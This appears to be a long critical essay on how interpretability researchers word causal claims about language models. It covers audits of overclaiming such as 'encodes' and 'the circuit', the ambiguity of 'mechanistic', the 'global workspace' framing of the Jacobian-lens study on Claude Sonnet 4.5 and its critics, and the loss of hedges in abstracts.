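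Researchers use a probe to estimate P(y | h), the probability of an output y among runs in which the activation happens to be h. They use an intervention to estimate P(y | do(h)), the probability of y when they set the activation to h themselves. The two probabilities can differ whenever something else influences both the activation and the output.

In the refusal example from Joshi and colleagues, the probe supports only the claim that refusal can be decoded from the layer. The probe may have learned to detect violent vocabulary, which is common in the requests the model refuses, or it may depend on a by-product of processing elsewhere. The experiment can't distinguish these cases from one in which the layer's activations cause the refusal.

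To learn about causes, researchers have to change something. In steering, for example, they add a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to a layer's activations while the model runs. If the model then refuses more requests, and the effect grows with the size of the vector, they can write "adding this vector makes the model refuse more often on the prompts we tested". Joshi and colleagues argue that this result still doesn't justify claiming that the model has an internal refusal variable. The vector may mix several concepts, other vectors may work equally well, and the effect may not involve the process the model normally uses to refuse.

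A counterfactual claim concerns a single run, such as whether a model that refused a particular request would have answered it if the activations at one layer had been different. Pearl's method for such questions has three steps: infer the background conditions from what happened, change the variable of interest, and work out the result while holding those conditions fixed. According to Joshi and colleagues, activation patching performs only the second step, so most "counterfactual" claims in interpretability are really claims about interventions.

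That argument is debatable for neural networks. Counterfactuals are hard in medicine because a doctor can't treat the same patient on the same day both with and without the drug. But researchers can run the same model on the same request with the same random seed and change only one activation, which seems to leave no background conditions to infer. Joshi and colleagues themselves list as an open question under what conditions patching and counterfactual reasoning give the same answer. Rerunning the model helps less with counterfactuals about concepts. To find out whether the model would have answered if it had classified the request as harmless, researchers must already know which activations amount to that classification.

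The definition of the top rung, counterfactuals, also varies. In the preprint, Joshi and colleagues define a counterfactual as the output for the same prompt under an unobserved intervention. In the abstract that the machine learning conference ICML lists under the title *Position*, they equate counterfactuals with "predictions of behaviour on unseen examples". These definitions differ, since a forecaster can predict tomorrow's weather well without being able to say what yesterday's would have been if the wind had been different.

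### Use, necessity and uniqueness

Readers may take "this layer encodes refusal" to mean that the model uses that information, but it may not. Joshi and colleagues cite an experiment by Elazar and colleagues (2021), who removed properties from a model's activations and measured how much its predictions worsened. They found that how easily a probe could extract a property was a poor guide to how much the model depended on it.

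"This layer computes refusal" implies that the computation happens in that layer. An accurate probe on the twelfth layer doesn't show this, because it would be just as accurate if the fifth layer had computed refusal and the later layers had only passed the result along.

The verb "controls" can describe what researchers do with a vector or what the vector does in the model. After a successful steering experiment, researchers can control refusals with their vector. But "this vector controls refusal" suggests that the model's ordinary refusals depend on it. The experiment showed only that the vector is sufficient to cause refusals, not that it is necessary for them. Suppose either of two components can trigger a refusal. Activating the first makes the model refuse, but if researchers disable it, the second triggers the refusal instead, so the first is sufficient in these conditions but not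 necessary.

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) points out that counterfactual tests for necessity can miss causes that are each sufficient alone. If either of two components is enough to produce refusal, researchers who disable them one at a time see no change either time, and may conclude that neither matters. Mueller adds that dependence in a network often isn't transitive. Changing A may change B, and changing B may change the output, yet changing A may leave the output as it was. So a result from a higher rung can also mislead, and "this component plays no role in refusal" can be as much of an overclaim as "this component controls refusal".

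A circuit search returns one set of components that reproduces a behaviour, and Joshi and colleagues note that which set it returns can depend on the starting point and other search choices. Calling the result "the circuit for refusal" implies that there is no other. But "the" can also simply refer back to something already mentioned, as in "We found a circuit of twenty components. The circuit fails on long prompts." In a title, nothing comes before it, so readers have more reason to read "the" as a claim of uniqueness.

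The present tense can overclaim too. "These components mediate refusal" has no stated limits, but the experiment covered only certain prompts in one model, perhaps all built from the same template. Joshi and colleagues list such generalisation among the common problems in the papers they studied, but their scores don't measure it.

### An audit of 186 claims

Joshi and colleagues call their audit a pilot study. It covers 186 claims from 50 papers on model internals. The papers date from 2021 to 2026 and come from the main machine learning and natural language processing venues, their workshops, and from preprint servers. They chose the papers to span the main methods but did not sample them at random.

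Each claim gets two numbers. The method rung is the highest rung on which the experiment provides evidence. Probing and recording activations count as 1. Patching, steering and disabling components count as 2. The third rung requires something stronger, such as a test of necessity or a proof that no other mechanism exists. The claim rung depends on the wording:

- Rung 1 includes "correlates with", "predicts" and "is decodable".
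- Rung 2 includes "causally affects", "mediates" and "is sufficient for".
- Rung 3 includes "encodes", "represents", "computes", "stores" and "the circuit".

The score is max(0, claim rung − method rung). A sentence that claims less than its method could support gets zero instead of a negative score, so cautious claims can't cancel out bold ones.

By these rules, "this layer encodes grammatical number" scores 3 − 1 = 2 when the evidence is a probe, and "we identify the circuit for refusal" scores 3 − 2 = 1 when the evidence is activation patching. Both claims would score zero if they were reworded as "grammatical number is decodable from this layer" and "patching these components changes how often the model refuses".

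A score of zero doesn't mean that a claim is well supported, because the audit can't detect problems such as a missing control.

One claim was a conceptual analysis with no method to rank, which left 185. Of these, 99 (53.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 44% to 63%) scored above zero. Most were one rung too high. The other 23 (12.4% of all claims) were two rungs too high, meaning they used words from the top rung for work that only observed the model.

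Strong wording was about as common in abstracts (53.3% of 135 claims) as elsewhere in the papers (52.9% of 51 claims). Joshi and colleagues therefore suspected a habit of the field rather than the shortness of abstracts, which authors often blame. With only 51 claims from outside abstracts, though, they could easily have missed a moderate difference.

The rate varied more by type of paper. In the 16 papers that searched for circuits, an average of 64% of the claims scored above zero, compared with 35% in the seven applied papers. Joshi and colleagues think this is because applied researchers describe how well a system works ("probes fail to generalise") and have less need for verbs that describe what happens inside the model. That is plausible, but with only seven applied papers, a single one could move the average by up to 14 percentage points.

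The breakdown by method lists 36 claims with evidence from the first rung, 150 from the second and none from the third. Every claim with a top-rung word therefore scored at least 1, however good the experiment was. Of the 36 claims with first-rung evidence, 23 were two rungs too high, so at most 13 of the 99 positive scores can have come from milder causal words such as "mediates". So the headline figure is close to a count of "encodes", "represents", "the circuit" and similar phrases, and its meaning depends heavily on whether those words belong on the top rung.

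### How firm the 53.5% is

Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic language model, read the papers, picked out the claims and assigned the rungs by following a written codebook. People defined the rungs, reviewed the worked examples and set up a check of 43 claims against the original papers. About seven needed corrections, mostly because Claude had recorded the wrong location for a claim, but in two cases because it had missed that the researchers intervened on the model they were studying.

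Joshi and colleagues then gave all 186 claims to seven language models, including Opus 4.5 again, with the same codebook and examples. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, and had set a target beforehand of more than 0.6. Alpha was 0.66 for the method rung but only 0.56 for the claim rung. All seven models chose the same method rung for 70% of the claims and the same claim rung for 34%. It was evidently harder to determine what a sentence asserts than what the experimenters did, even with a codebook that lists the verbs.

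The share of claims above zero ranged from 34.4% with DeepSeek V3 to 65.6% with Mistral Large, and averaged 51% across the seven models. Opus 4.5 gave 41.9% with the fixed prompt, almost 12 points below its original result. Joshi and colleagues attribute the difference to the first session, in which the model could search for papers, refine its labels and receive human guidance. That may be right, but the extra guidance could have made the labels better or just stricter, and nobody can tell which without an independent set of human labels.

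The interval of 44% to 63% covers only the uncertainty from sampling papers. The choice of labeller moves the result further in both directions, so "between a third and two thirds" is a fairer summary of the evidence than "roughly half".

Two of the coding rules push the figure up. The first is that a hedge doesn't lower a claim's rung, since a policymaker who skims an abstract may miss it, so "may encode" scores the same as "encodes". This rule mattered little, because the labeller noted an explicit hedge for only three of the 99 claims, and dropping those would give 52%. The second is that the labeller ignored qualifications elsewhere in the paper, so an author who writes "the circuit" in the abstract and "other circuits may exist" in the discussion gets the same score as one who never says so.

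Joshi and colleagues also rescored as zero the 12 claims whose score rested only on a conventional verb or on "the". The rate fell to 47.0%, and they conclude that the true figure lies between 47% and 54%, depending on the coding. That range is too narrow, because at least 86 of the positive scores involve top-rung words, and a reader who regards more than 12 of them as conventional would get a rate below 47%.

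Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the rate as evidence that the field's findings are untrustworthy. It reflects how someone could read the words, not what the authors meant or whether their results hold up. One of the papers they used as a worked example used the phrase "fully reverse-engineering" about an algorithm after experiments from the first two rungs, and several other groups have since replicated its findings.

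### Where "encodes" belongs

The case for putting "encodes" on the top rung is weak. Joshi and colleagues put it there in their codebook, but their checklist for authors lists "X encodes Y" as an example of an association, the lowest rung. A probe-based claim that "this layer encodes grammatical number" therefore matches its method and scores zero by the checklist, but scores two, the maximum, by the codebook.

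The paper also puts "encodes" in two other places on the ladder. Its section on probes says that intervening on the relevant direction and observing a change in behaviour would settle whether a model encodes a concept, which makes "encodes" a second-rung claim. Its counterfactual example about the Eiffel Tower says that even third-rung evidence wouldn't justify "layer 5 encodes location".

These may be slips in a long appendix, but the word is ambiguous. If a paper about the wording of causal claims doesn't stick to one sense, other authors can't count on their readers to do so. Authors who mean "decodable" can avoid the ambiguity by using that word.

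"The circuit" raises a similar problem. The codebook treats it as a top-rung phrase because it implies uniqueness, but Joshi and colleagues say in their discussion of uniqueness that it isn't a matter of rungs. The researchers have the right kind of evidence but haven't ruled out the alternatives. A score of 1 for "the circuit" therefore reflects a real gap, but researchers would need to search for other circuits to close it, and evidence from a higher rung wouldn't close it.

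### Unstated assumptions

A second audit, from May 2026, concerns identification assumptions, the conditions that must hold for a measured effect to support a causal conclusion. For example, when researchers patch an activation and the output changes, they usually assume that the patch acted through the route the model normally uses, but it might have activated an otherwise dormant pathway.

Interpretability researchers disagree about how much this possibility matters. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe a dispute over the word "illusion". One side applies it to directions whose causal role appears only when someone intervenes on them. The other side sees these effects as a natural result of how the model arranges its information, and therefore as evidence about its real structure.

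Papers rarely give reasons to think a circuit is unique. They tend to report a validation score, such as how closely the circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour. A high score is useful, but a second circuit might score just as well.

The audit began with ten papers that one coder chose deliberately from four branches of the field. None had a section on identification assumptions, and papers repeatedly presented validation scores as if they established the causal claim. Ten hand-picked papers can show that the problem exists in several branches but not how common it is.

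Two people then coded 30 papers. They agreed that 19 of the abstracts offered validation in place of assumptions, and the total rises to 26 if it includes abstracts that only one of them flagged. The 19 included all six papers about sparse autoencoders, but only two of the seven about activation patching. The coders agreed on 77% of the papers, but chance alone would produce much of that agreement, and their kappa was only 0.43.

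The audit's least informative result is that none of the 30 papers had a section on assumptions, though its conclusion presents this as the robust finding. The coders worked from titles, abstracts and other metadata, and an abstract almost never lists a paper's sections, so they would probably have counted zero even if every paper had such a section. A further check on 20 of the papers also found none, but it too used only abstracts. The only evidence about what full papers contain still comes from the original ten.

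The counts for validation scores are better founded because they describe what the abstracts do, but they don't show whether the papers state their assumptions later.

### "Mechanistic"

The field's name is ambiguous in the same way as its verbs. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 for work on image classifiers. He wanted to distinguish the study of circuits from the dominant method of the time, which highlighted the pixels that most affected a classification and was increasingly criticized. The first explicit definition, in 2021, compared the work to recovering a program's source code from its compiled form.

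In its strictest sense, "mechanistic" describes work that identifies a network's causal mechanisms. Saphra and Wiegreffe think the word came to cover any study of a model's internals, including studies that only record correlations, because looking inside a network is the first step towards identifying those mechanisms. They observe that current work called mechanistic rarely refers to causality.

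The other two senses of "mechanistic" depend on who does the work. Many of the researchers who took up the term came from outside language processing, often because they worried about the risks of advanced AI, and they published on blogs and forums. "Mechanistic" came to mean that community's work. Researchers from the older language processing community, who had used probes and interventions for years, then adopted the label too, and it spread to the whole field. Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute this partly to incentives, since the newer community attracted students and grants.

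The resulting boundaries can be odd. In a popular 2022 guide, Neel Nanda, a leading researcher in the newer community, classed activation patching as mechanistic but did not class the paper he credited with the technique that way.

Some researchers have tried to tighten the definition by requiring a complete causal path from input to output. That would exclude most of the early work, including one of the best-known findings, induction heads. These are components that help a model continue a repeated pattern. Given "ABABA", they attend to what came after an earlier "A", which helps the model predict "B". A complete account would also have to explain how the model recognises the repetition and how it gets from the earlier "B" to its prediction.

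"A mechanistic explanation of refusal" may therefore mean a causal account, or only that the authors examined some activations. Neither audit counted uses of "mechanistic". Joshi and colleagues scored individual claims, but the word usually describes a whole paper, so it can raise a reader's expectations even when every sentence in the results matches its method.

### Shorthand and its readers

Many researchers would reply that this wording doesn't confuse the readers who matter, because specialists know what a probe can show and read "encodes" as "a probe can recover it". The wording appears at a similar rate in abstracts and main texts, which fits this defence because it suggests a convention more than an attempt to sell the paper.

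The defence is well supported for "represents". *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange et al., 2026) compares how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists use the word and finds three accepted senses. In the weakest, an internal state represents whatever it carries information about, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. The paper describes this sense as fairly common in machine learning. In the second, the information must also be relevant to the system's goals or in a form that the rest of the system could use, and success with a linear probe is a standard test of that. Only the third requires the system to actually use the information.

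On this account, a researcher who writes "this layer represents grammatical number" after a sound probing experiment is using the word correctly. Baker and colleagues say the more demanding senses are not more correct, because different senses suit different research. The codebook always places "represents" on the top rung, which excludes the first two senses.

But Baker and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that specialists distinguish the senses. They write that when a neuroscientist shows only that neurons respond to some property of an image, the word "representation" is often taken to imply that other brain regions use the information. If experts read the word this way, a supposedly shared convention does little to prevent misreading.

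The weak sense also doesn't allow for misrepresentation, which safety researchers need to be able to describe. Baker and colleagues give the example of someone wearing glasses that flip their view, who reaches left for an object on the right. It is natural to say that the person's visual system misrepresents the object's location, but in the weak sense it doesn't, because the flipped image carries just as much information about the object as a normal one. By the same reasoning, "the model represented the dangerous request as harmless" makes sense only if "represented" means more than that a probe could recover information.

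The defence is harder to make for outsiders, who have no reason to know that, in "the circuit that controls deception", "the" may mean "a" and "controls" may mean "changed the output on our prompts". They would naturally infer that disabling the circuit would stop the deception, although a second circuit might take over. Words borrowed from psychology, such as "knows", carry a similar risk. Joshi and colleagues scored the words at face value because they designed their audit with these readers in mind.

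However, they didn't ask any such readers, and the second audit didn't include any either. The labels came from language models following a codebook, or from people applying a researcher's categories. Researchers could easily test this directly by showing specialists and policy staff the sentence "this layer encodes refusal" and asking whether erasing that information from the layer would change the model's behaviour. If the specialists said "not necessarily" and the policy staff said "yes", the shorthand would be harmless inside the field but misleading outside it. If many specialists also said "yes", the verb would be a problem in ordinary papers too.

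## Words borrowed from minds, brains and biology

In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that AI researchers named their programs after the abilities they hoped to build. He suggested that a programmer with a procedure called UNDERSTAND should rename it G0034 and see whether anyone still believes it understands. He thought the name of the General Problem Solver, a program for solving puzzles, had caused a lot of needless excitement.

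In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) found the same habit in modern machine learning and called it suggestive definition. Researchers give a technical meaning to a word such as "curiosity", and readers add the everyday meaning although nobody has argued that it applies. Lipton and Steinhardt did not want to ban such words, which can also acknowledge where an idea came from.

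A name can mislead for longer than a verb such as "encodes". An author can drop the verb in the next paper, but everyone who writes about a named object has to use its name or explain a new one.

### Measuring human-like descriptions

*AnthroScore* (Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues, 2024) automatically measures how much a sentence's wording presents an AI system as human. It hides the mention of the system and uses a language model to estimate which pronouns would fit the gap. The score is log(P(human) / P(non-human)), where P(human) is the total probability of pronouns such as "he" and "she", and P(non-human) is that of "it" and its variants. A score of zero means both kinds fit equally well. "___ struggled with the last question" should score higher than "___ has seven billion parameters".

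They applied the measure to about 15 years of research papers in computer science and language processing. Scores rose over the period and were highest in papers about language models. News headlines scored higher than the papers they covered. These findings concern computer science in general, not interpretability.

The measure is more flexible than the promotional lexicon because it doesn't need a list of suspect words. But it doesn't assess whether a human-like description is accurate, and it is likely to miss borrowed nouns. For example, "The J-space acts as a global workspace" paraphrases the central claim of a paper that Anthropic researchers published in July 2026. The sentence compares part of a language model to a theory of human consciousness, but it would get a low score because the pronoun "it" fits naturally in place of "The J-space".

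### The Jacobian lens

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked for the internal states that a model could put into words. They developed a method called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, and applied it mainly to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A small change to one number in a middle layer's activations passes through the remaining layers and alters the final layer, both at the current word and at later ones. A Jacobian, ∂h_final/∂h, is a matrix that lists the sizes of all these effects. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the Jacobians from a thousand text samples to get one matrix J for each layer. The averaging is meant to remove effects that depend on one particular text.

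To read an activation h, they compute softmax(W · norm(Jh)), where norm rescales Jh, W is the matrix the model uses to turn its final layer into a score for every token (a word or piece of a word), and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The most probable tokens are those that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to produce, now or later.

The method also gives each token its own direction at each layer. The J-space consists of the activations that researchers can build by adding a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. It accounts for less than 10% of the variation in the model's activations.

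Gurnee and colleagues tested for five properties that theorists associate with conscious access in people:

- **Report.** They asked the model to think of a sport and name it. Before the answer, the J-lens showed "Soccer". When they replaced the soccer direction with the rugby one, the model answered "Rugby".
- **Control by instruction.** They told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, and "orange" topped the J-lens list partway through the sentence.
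- **Internal reasoning.** Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers "8", and "spider" appears in the middle layers. Replacing the spider direction with the ant one changed the answer to "6". Swaps of this kind succeeded for 70% of a set of 50 prompts.
- **Flexible use.** Replacing France with China changed the capital, the language and the continent that the model gave. Across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 swaps succeeded, or 101 at double strength. Number words did badly.
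- **Selectivity.** When the researchers replaced the Spanish direction with the French one, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as an author in the passage's language. But it still continued the passage in Spanish.

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the first result is partly built into the method, because they chose the directions for their effect on output words. The other results are more informative. In a stricter test of reasoning, they represented each intermediate step, such as "spider", by averaging activations over prompts that implied it, instead of using the J-lens. They then split that representation into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. Swapping the J-space part, which held about 10–15% of the variance, changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder changed it in 28%, and in only 6% when they prevented the swap from altering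 the J-space indirectly.

### What the name adds

"Global workspace" comes from a theory of consciousness that the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s. In this theory, the brain has many specialised processors that work unconsciously and in parallel. A piece of information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace, which broadcasts it to all the processors.

The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who developed the theory's best-known neural version, discuss the paper in an invited commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They explain that, on their theory, being conscious of something means that it has entered the workspace, "nothing more, nothing less".

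Gurnee and colleagues are more careful. They "take no position" on how conscious access relates to subjective experience. They also "do not claim that language models reproduce the full architecture" the theory attributes to the brain, and they say the J-lens captures the supposed workspace "only approximately and incompletely". But the title omits these limits and uses a term that already implies consciousness to some of the theory's leading supporters. Dehaene and Naccache write that the researchers "swap conscious contents" in the swapping experiments. Other readers first learned of the result from headlines such as Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026).

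The main result can do without the neuroscience:

> Claude Sonnet 4.5 stores some intermediate results along directions that also make related words more likely later in the text. Altering these directions often changed answers that depended on those results, but had little effect on more routine tasks, such as continuing a passage in the same language.

This version leaves out the suggestion that the directions belong to one system. Butlin, Shiller and colleagues, who study possible consciousness in AI, examine that suggestion in the *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a collection of invited responses that Anthropic published. They distinguish three claims. The weakest is that some of a model's representations are available for report and reasoning. A stronger claim is that these representations form a unified stream, with shared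 mechanisms that control what enters it and how it affects the rest of the model. The strongest is that the stream has the structure of a global workspace, including specialised modules that all receive its contents.

Butlin and colleagues find strong evidence for the first claim and suggestive evidence for the second. They don't object to the name, but they say the modules and the broadcast to all of them may be missing. "Form a Global Workspace" has the same problem as "the circuit", since it implies a single structure when the experiments mostly show that many individual directions have similar effects.

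The neutral version also drops several smaller borrowed terms, each of which means more in neuroscience than the experiments measured.

| Borrowed term | Meaning in neuroscience | What Gurnee and colleagues measured | Neutral term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast | All specialised modules receive the information | J-lens directions fit the inputs of more later components than other directions do | Widely read |
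| Ignition | One interpretation suddenly amplifies itself and spreads through the brain | Activations for a blend of two country names settle near one of them | Sharp transition |
| Limited capacity | The workspace handles one item at a time | About 25 word directions are active at once, perhaps making up six ideas | Sparse |
| Motor layers | Motor areas of the brain control movement | In the last few layers, the J-lens mostly shows the next word | Output layers |

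Dehaene and Naccache list further differences between brains and language models. A brain sustains the contents of its workspace through loops between regions, while a language model passes information through its layers in one direction and loops only by producing a word and reading it back. The model also has no body and no lasting memory of past conversations. Dehaene and Naccache still call the finding a landmark in consciousness research, though they have a stake in their own theory's success.

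### Objections to the framing

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel thinks the result was almost inevitable. In *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, he argues that Gurnee and colleagues selected states for their influence on reports, dropped the parts of the theory that don't apply to language models, and kept only properties that naturally accompany reportability. If consciousness just means being available for report, and reports are also the evidence for it, no experiment could separate consciousness from reportability, which would make the theory unfalsifiable.

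This is a good objection to using the paper as evidence of consciousness. It works less well against the claim about reasoning, which could have turned out false. The reportable directions might have been copies that the model used only to produce words, like a calculator's display, which can be changed without affecting the next calculation. But changing "spider" to "ant" changed the number of legs in the model's answer.

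Hoel's argument about broadcast is stronger. The J-lens picks out directions with large average effects on later layers, so we should expect many later components to respond to them. Butlin and colleagues raise the same possibility.

Hoel also questions the division of the model into "sensory", "workspace" and "motor" layers. Gurnee and colleagues compared the J-lens directions at different layers and found three blocks in Sonnet 4.5, but they describe their judgement about where the workspace ends as "somewhat post-hoc". Hoel cites someone else's early analysis of open models, in which the three sharp blocks don't appear.

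Neel Nanda, who leads a language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, also got a less tidy result. In the same collection of commentaries, he reports finding four or five overlapping bands in Qwen 3.6 27B, an open Chinese model. He writes that his team replicated the paper's core claims, which is a generous summary of mixed results. The tests of report and of control by instruction worked to some extent, as did some tests with other languages, but those with poetry and arithmetic failed. In two-step factual questions, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate step, so the test gave no clear evidence that the model used the step. Nanda suspects easy questions, a weaker model or mistakes by his team, and any of these could be right.

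Ravid Shwartz Ziv, a machine learning researcher, objects that the experiments don't depend on the framing. Nanda's commentary supports this, because he explains most of the results without the theory. A model that answers a two-step question in one pass has to keep the first result somewhere. If many parts of the network use that result, storing it in a consistent direction is efficient. For example, when another Claude model calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-lens showed 21, 42 and 49 at successively later layers, as expected if the model does the arithmetic in steps.

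Nanda calls the store a "cognitive space" or "working memory". The second term also comes from psychology, but it implies less, because computers have working memory too and few people think that makes them conscious.

Aran Nayebi, who works on both AI and neuroscience, objects that the match is too broad. Eric Schwitzgebel's *Does Global Workspace Theory Solve the Question of AI Consciousness?* describes global workspace theory as a family of theories, some of which require only that information be widely accessible. A researcher can therefore always find a looser version when a stricter one doesn't fit. Loose versions fit even an ordinary computer processor, whose registers hold a few intermediate results that many different instructions can use and that a program can print on request. The selectivity result makes the language model a closer match than a processor, but only to one part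 of the theory, and the other parts remain untested.

### Experiments that came from the theory

The best defence of the framing is that it led to experiments nobody would otherwise have run. Dehaene and Naccache discussed drafts with the Anthropic team in May and June 2026, and in their commentary they mark the results that came in after their first version.

One concerned ignition, a sudden response once a stimulus passes a threshold. They had pointed out that the paper didn't demonstrate this in the J-space and proposed testing for it by showing the model a stimulus at different strengths, such as an image at varying contrast. Gurnee and colleagues report a related experiment in which they blended the numerical codes for two country names in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In early layers, the activations shifted gradually as the blend changed. From about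 38% of the way through the model, they stayed near one country and then jumped to the other. The jumps began roughly where the J-lens had started to give meaningful results, as the theory would predict.

An AI researcher commenting under Hoel's essay argues that the workspace framing adds no predictions and that ignition, the one property that would distinguish it, is missing. The blending experiment weakens that argument but doesn't refute it. Janiak and colleagues, whom Gurnee and colleagues cite, had already found sharp boundaries between stable regions in middle layers, so a sharp transition isn't specific to a workspace. The agreement between the two starting points is better evidence, but it comes from a model whose block structure other models don't clearly share.

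Another experiment adapted a psychological test in which people must avoid an obvious answer. The researchers gave the model a passage about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, then asked it to name either the country or a different one. When they removed the direction for "France" from early workspace layers, the model could still name France, but it failed to avoid the name about five times as often. Removing it from late layers made "France" less likely under both instructions.

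The idea of a store for intermediate results can explain this too, since avoiding a word takes an extra step. But that explanation came afterwards, and nobody seems to have proposed the experiment on that basis. The theory did not predict which layers would matter either.

A third proposal came from conditioning experiments, in which people and animals learn to link two events. Dehaene and Naccache argue that learning the link requires conscious access when there is a gap between the events. In the version for Claude, the first word of a sequence determines the last, with a varying number of distracting words between them. In preliminary results, removing the J-space contents impaired Claude's prediction of the last word across longer gaps but not when the two words were adjacent.

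These are real benefits, and Dehaene and Naccache are probably right that rival theories of consciousness offer fewer concrete suggestions. The benefits justify using the theory to plan experiments and crediting it in the paper. They are a weaker reason to put its central term in the title, because a theory can lead to a good experiment without describing the result well.

### Do the labels refer to anything?

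In *Reify This*, Weatherby, Shoemaker and Recht (2026) accuse much of interpretability research of reification, which means treating an abstraction as if it were a thing. They compare the field to early research on intelligence. Psychologists such as Charles Spearman used factor analysis, a statistical method that summarises many correlated measurements with a few numbers, and found that one number captured much of the pattern in people's test scores. They called it *g*, for general intelligence, and then used it to explain the scores it came from. Stephen Jay Gould's *The Mismeasure of Man* made the criticism of *g* famous. Factor analysis will summarise any table of numbers, even one that combines oak trees, boat speeds and cat whiskers, so finding a factor doesn't prove that it exists outside the analysis.

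Weatherby and colleagues describe a sparse autoencoder as a modern, more computationally intensive form of factor analysis. Their main example is Anthropic's 2024 experiment in which one dictionary entry responded to text and images of the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers fixed that entry's activity at an artificial value, Claude said that it was the bridge. The team had Claude label the dictionary's millions of other entries. Weatherby and colleagues see this as a second reification, since a model now supplies the interpretation that psychologists once had to supply themselves. They quote nonsensical labels from later work by other researchers. For instance, "Homer takes us on an epic journey" was labeled "numeric values and related words".

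They call the bridge a cherry-picked example, which is fair. But they give only three examples of bad labels and no error rate, so they show that automatic labels can be badly wrong but not how often.

The best reply is that interpretability researchers can change a direction in a model, predict a specific effect and compare it with the effect of changing other directions. Spearman could not raise someone's *g* and see which test scores improved, and nobody can use the factor from the table of oak trees to make boats faster. In the two-step questions, Gurnee and colleagues found the intermediate results by a separate method, and the J-space part of each still had most of the effect. That would be unlikely if the J-space were only a by-product of the J-lens calculation.

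The J-lens also avoids labels that a model makes up, because it labels each direction with the token whose probability that direction raises. People still have to decide what the tokens mean. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't make sense of some readouts and haven't measured how common these are.

This reply applies only to directions that someone has tested. One successful experiment with a bridge doesn't show that millions of other dictionary entries are concepts, and forcing an entry to an extreme value may not reveal what it does in normal use. Until researchers have tested an entry, "active on these texts" is a safer description than "the concept of sadness".

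### A test for borrowed words

McDermott's renaming exercise can serve as a test. A reader replaces the borrowed word with a neutral one, then looks for an experimental result that the borrowed word would lead them to expect and the neutral one wouldn't. If there is none, the borrowed word adds only associations.

The term "motor layers" leads to no predictions that "output layers" doesn't, and much of the biological vocabulary has the same problem. Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder, has compared the elegance of machine learning to that of biology, and Weatherby and colleagues trace the idea that AI systems are grown more than built to him. The comparison correctly suggests that researchers have to discover a model's internal structure by experiment, but so does saying that an automatic process set its parameters. "Grown" also suggests a living thing with its own needs, a claim that requires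 separate evidence.

The term "global workspace" is more useful because it led researchers to expect that the same information would matter for some tasks and not others, and that avoiding a word would depend on the J-space more than saying the word would. A neutral term such as "shared store" allows both results but gives less reason to expect them. Deciding between the two descriptions would take a result that one allows and the other rules out.

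The paper's claim about self-monitoring still needs such a test. Gurnee and colleagues told the model to copy a sentence without thinking about something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The word "damn" and words related to failure often appeared in the J-lens readout. In the introduction, they write that "damn" appears when the model fails to suppress a thought, and they present this as a sign that it monitors its own behaviour. Dehaene and Naccache repeat the observation and compare it to human error detection. But in the detailed results, Gurnee and colleagues call the self-monitoring interpretation speculative and admit that the instruction alone could have produced the words.

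The two explanations predict different results when researchers remove the bridge direction. If the model produces the words because it detects a failure, they should become rarer, since there is no longer an unwanted thought to detect. If the words are only a reaction to being told not to think about something, they should appear just as often.

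## Missing caveats: hedging and spin in abstracts

Gurnee and colleagues warned after the introduction that self-monitoring was only a speculative interpretation, so anyone who stopped reading there missed the warning. Leaving a caveat out of the abstract is worse, because many people read only the abstract.

### What hedges do

The linguist Ken Hyland studied hedges in 26 molecular biology articles and argued that they help scientists get their claims accepted. Writers use them to anticipate objections by stating a claim with "precision, caution, and diplomatic deference to the views of colleagues".

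The muted report of the plural-noun probe includes the hedge "The activations may still carry some information about grammatical number." The word "may" matches the claim to the weak evidence. It also protects the writers if a better experiment finds nothing, and it allows for readers who think the probe only memorised words.

An informative hedge shows readers what is uncertain and roughly how much it matters, as in "Much of the score may come from memorising words, because the control reached 80%". A ritual hedge, such as "may suggest some grasp of grammatical number", only signals caution. An easy way to spot a ritual hedge is to check whether it would fit another paper equally well, as "further work is needed" would.

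Routine hedges are also easily lost. Horn (2001) observes in *The Consequences of Citing Hedged Statements in Scientific Research Articles* that scientists often change the hedges when they paraphrase earlier conclusions, which changes how uncertain those conclusions seem. A writer can drop a "may" without noticing, whereas one who leaves out a control score has probably at least read the score.

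### Fewer hedges in *Science* and in machine learning

Yao, Wei and Wang (2023), in *Promoting research by reducing uncertainty in academic writing*, searched the full texts of more than 2,600 research articles published in *Science* between 1997 and 2021 for about 50 hedges, such as "could", "seem" and "approximately". The rate fell from 115.8 to 67.4 hedges per 10,000 words. These figures come from *Science*'s news team, as quoted in Behind the Black's *Scientists increasingly put politics over uncertainty in their research papers*. The counts don't show why hedging declined, though the blog blames politics in its headline.

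It can't show that the authors became overconfident either. The count includes phrases like "approximately 5 millilitres", which would become less common as instruments became more precise. The journal's mix of fields may also have changed. Stavrova and colleagues cite a similar shift in biochemistry papers, where boosters became more common as hedges declined. That is better evidence of growing confidence, because more precise instruments wouldn't lead authors to write "clearly" more often.

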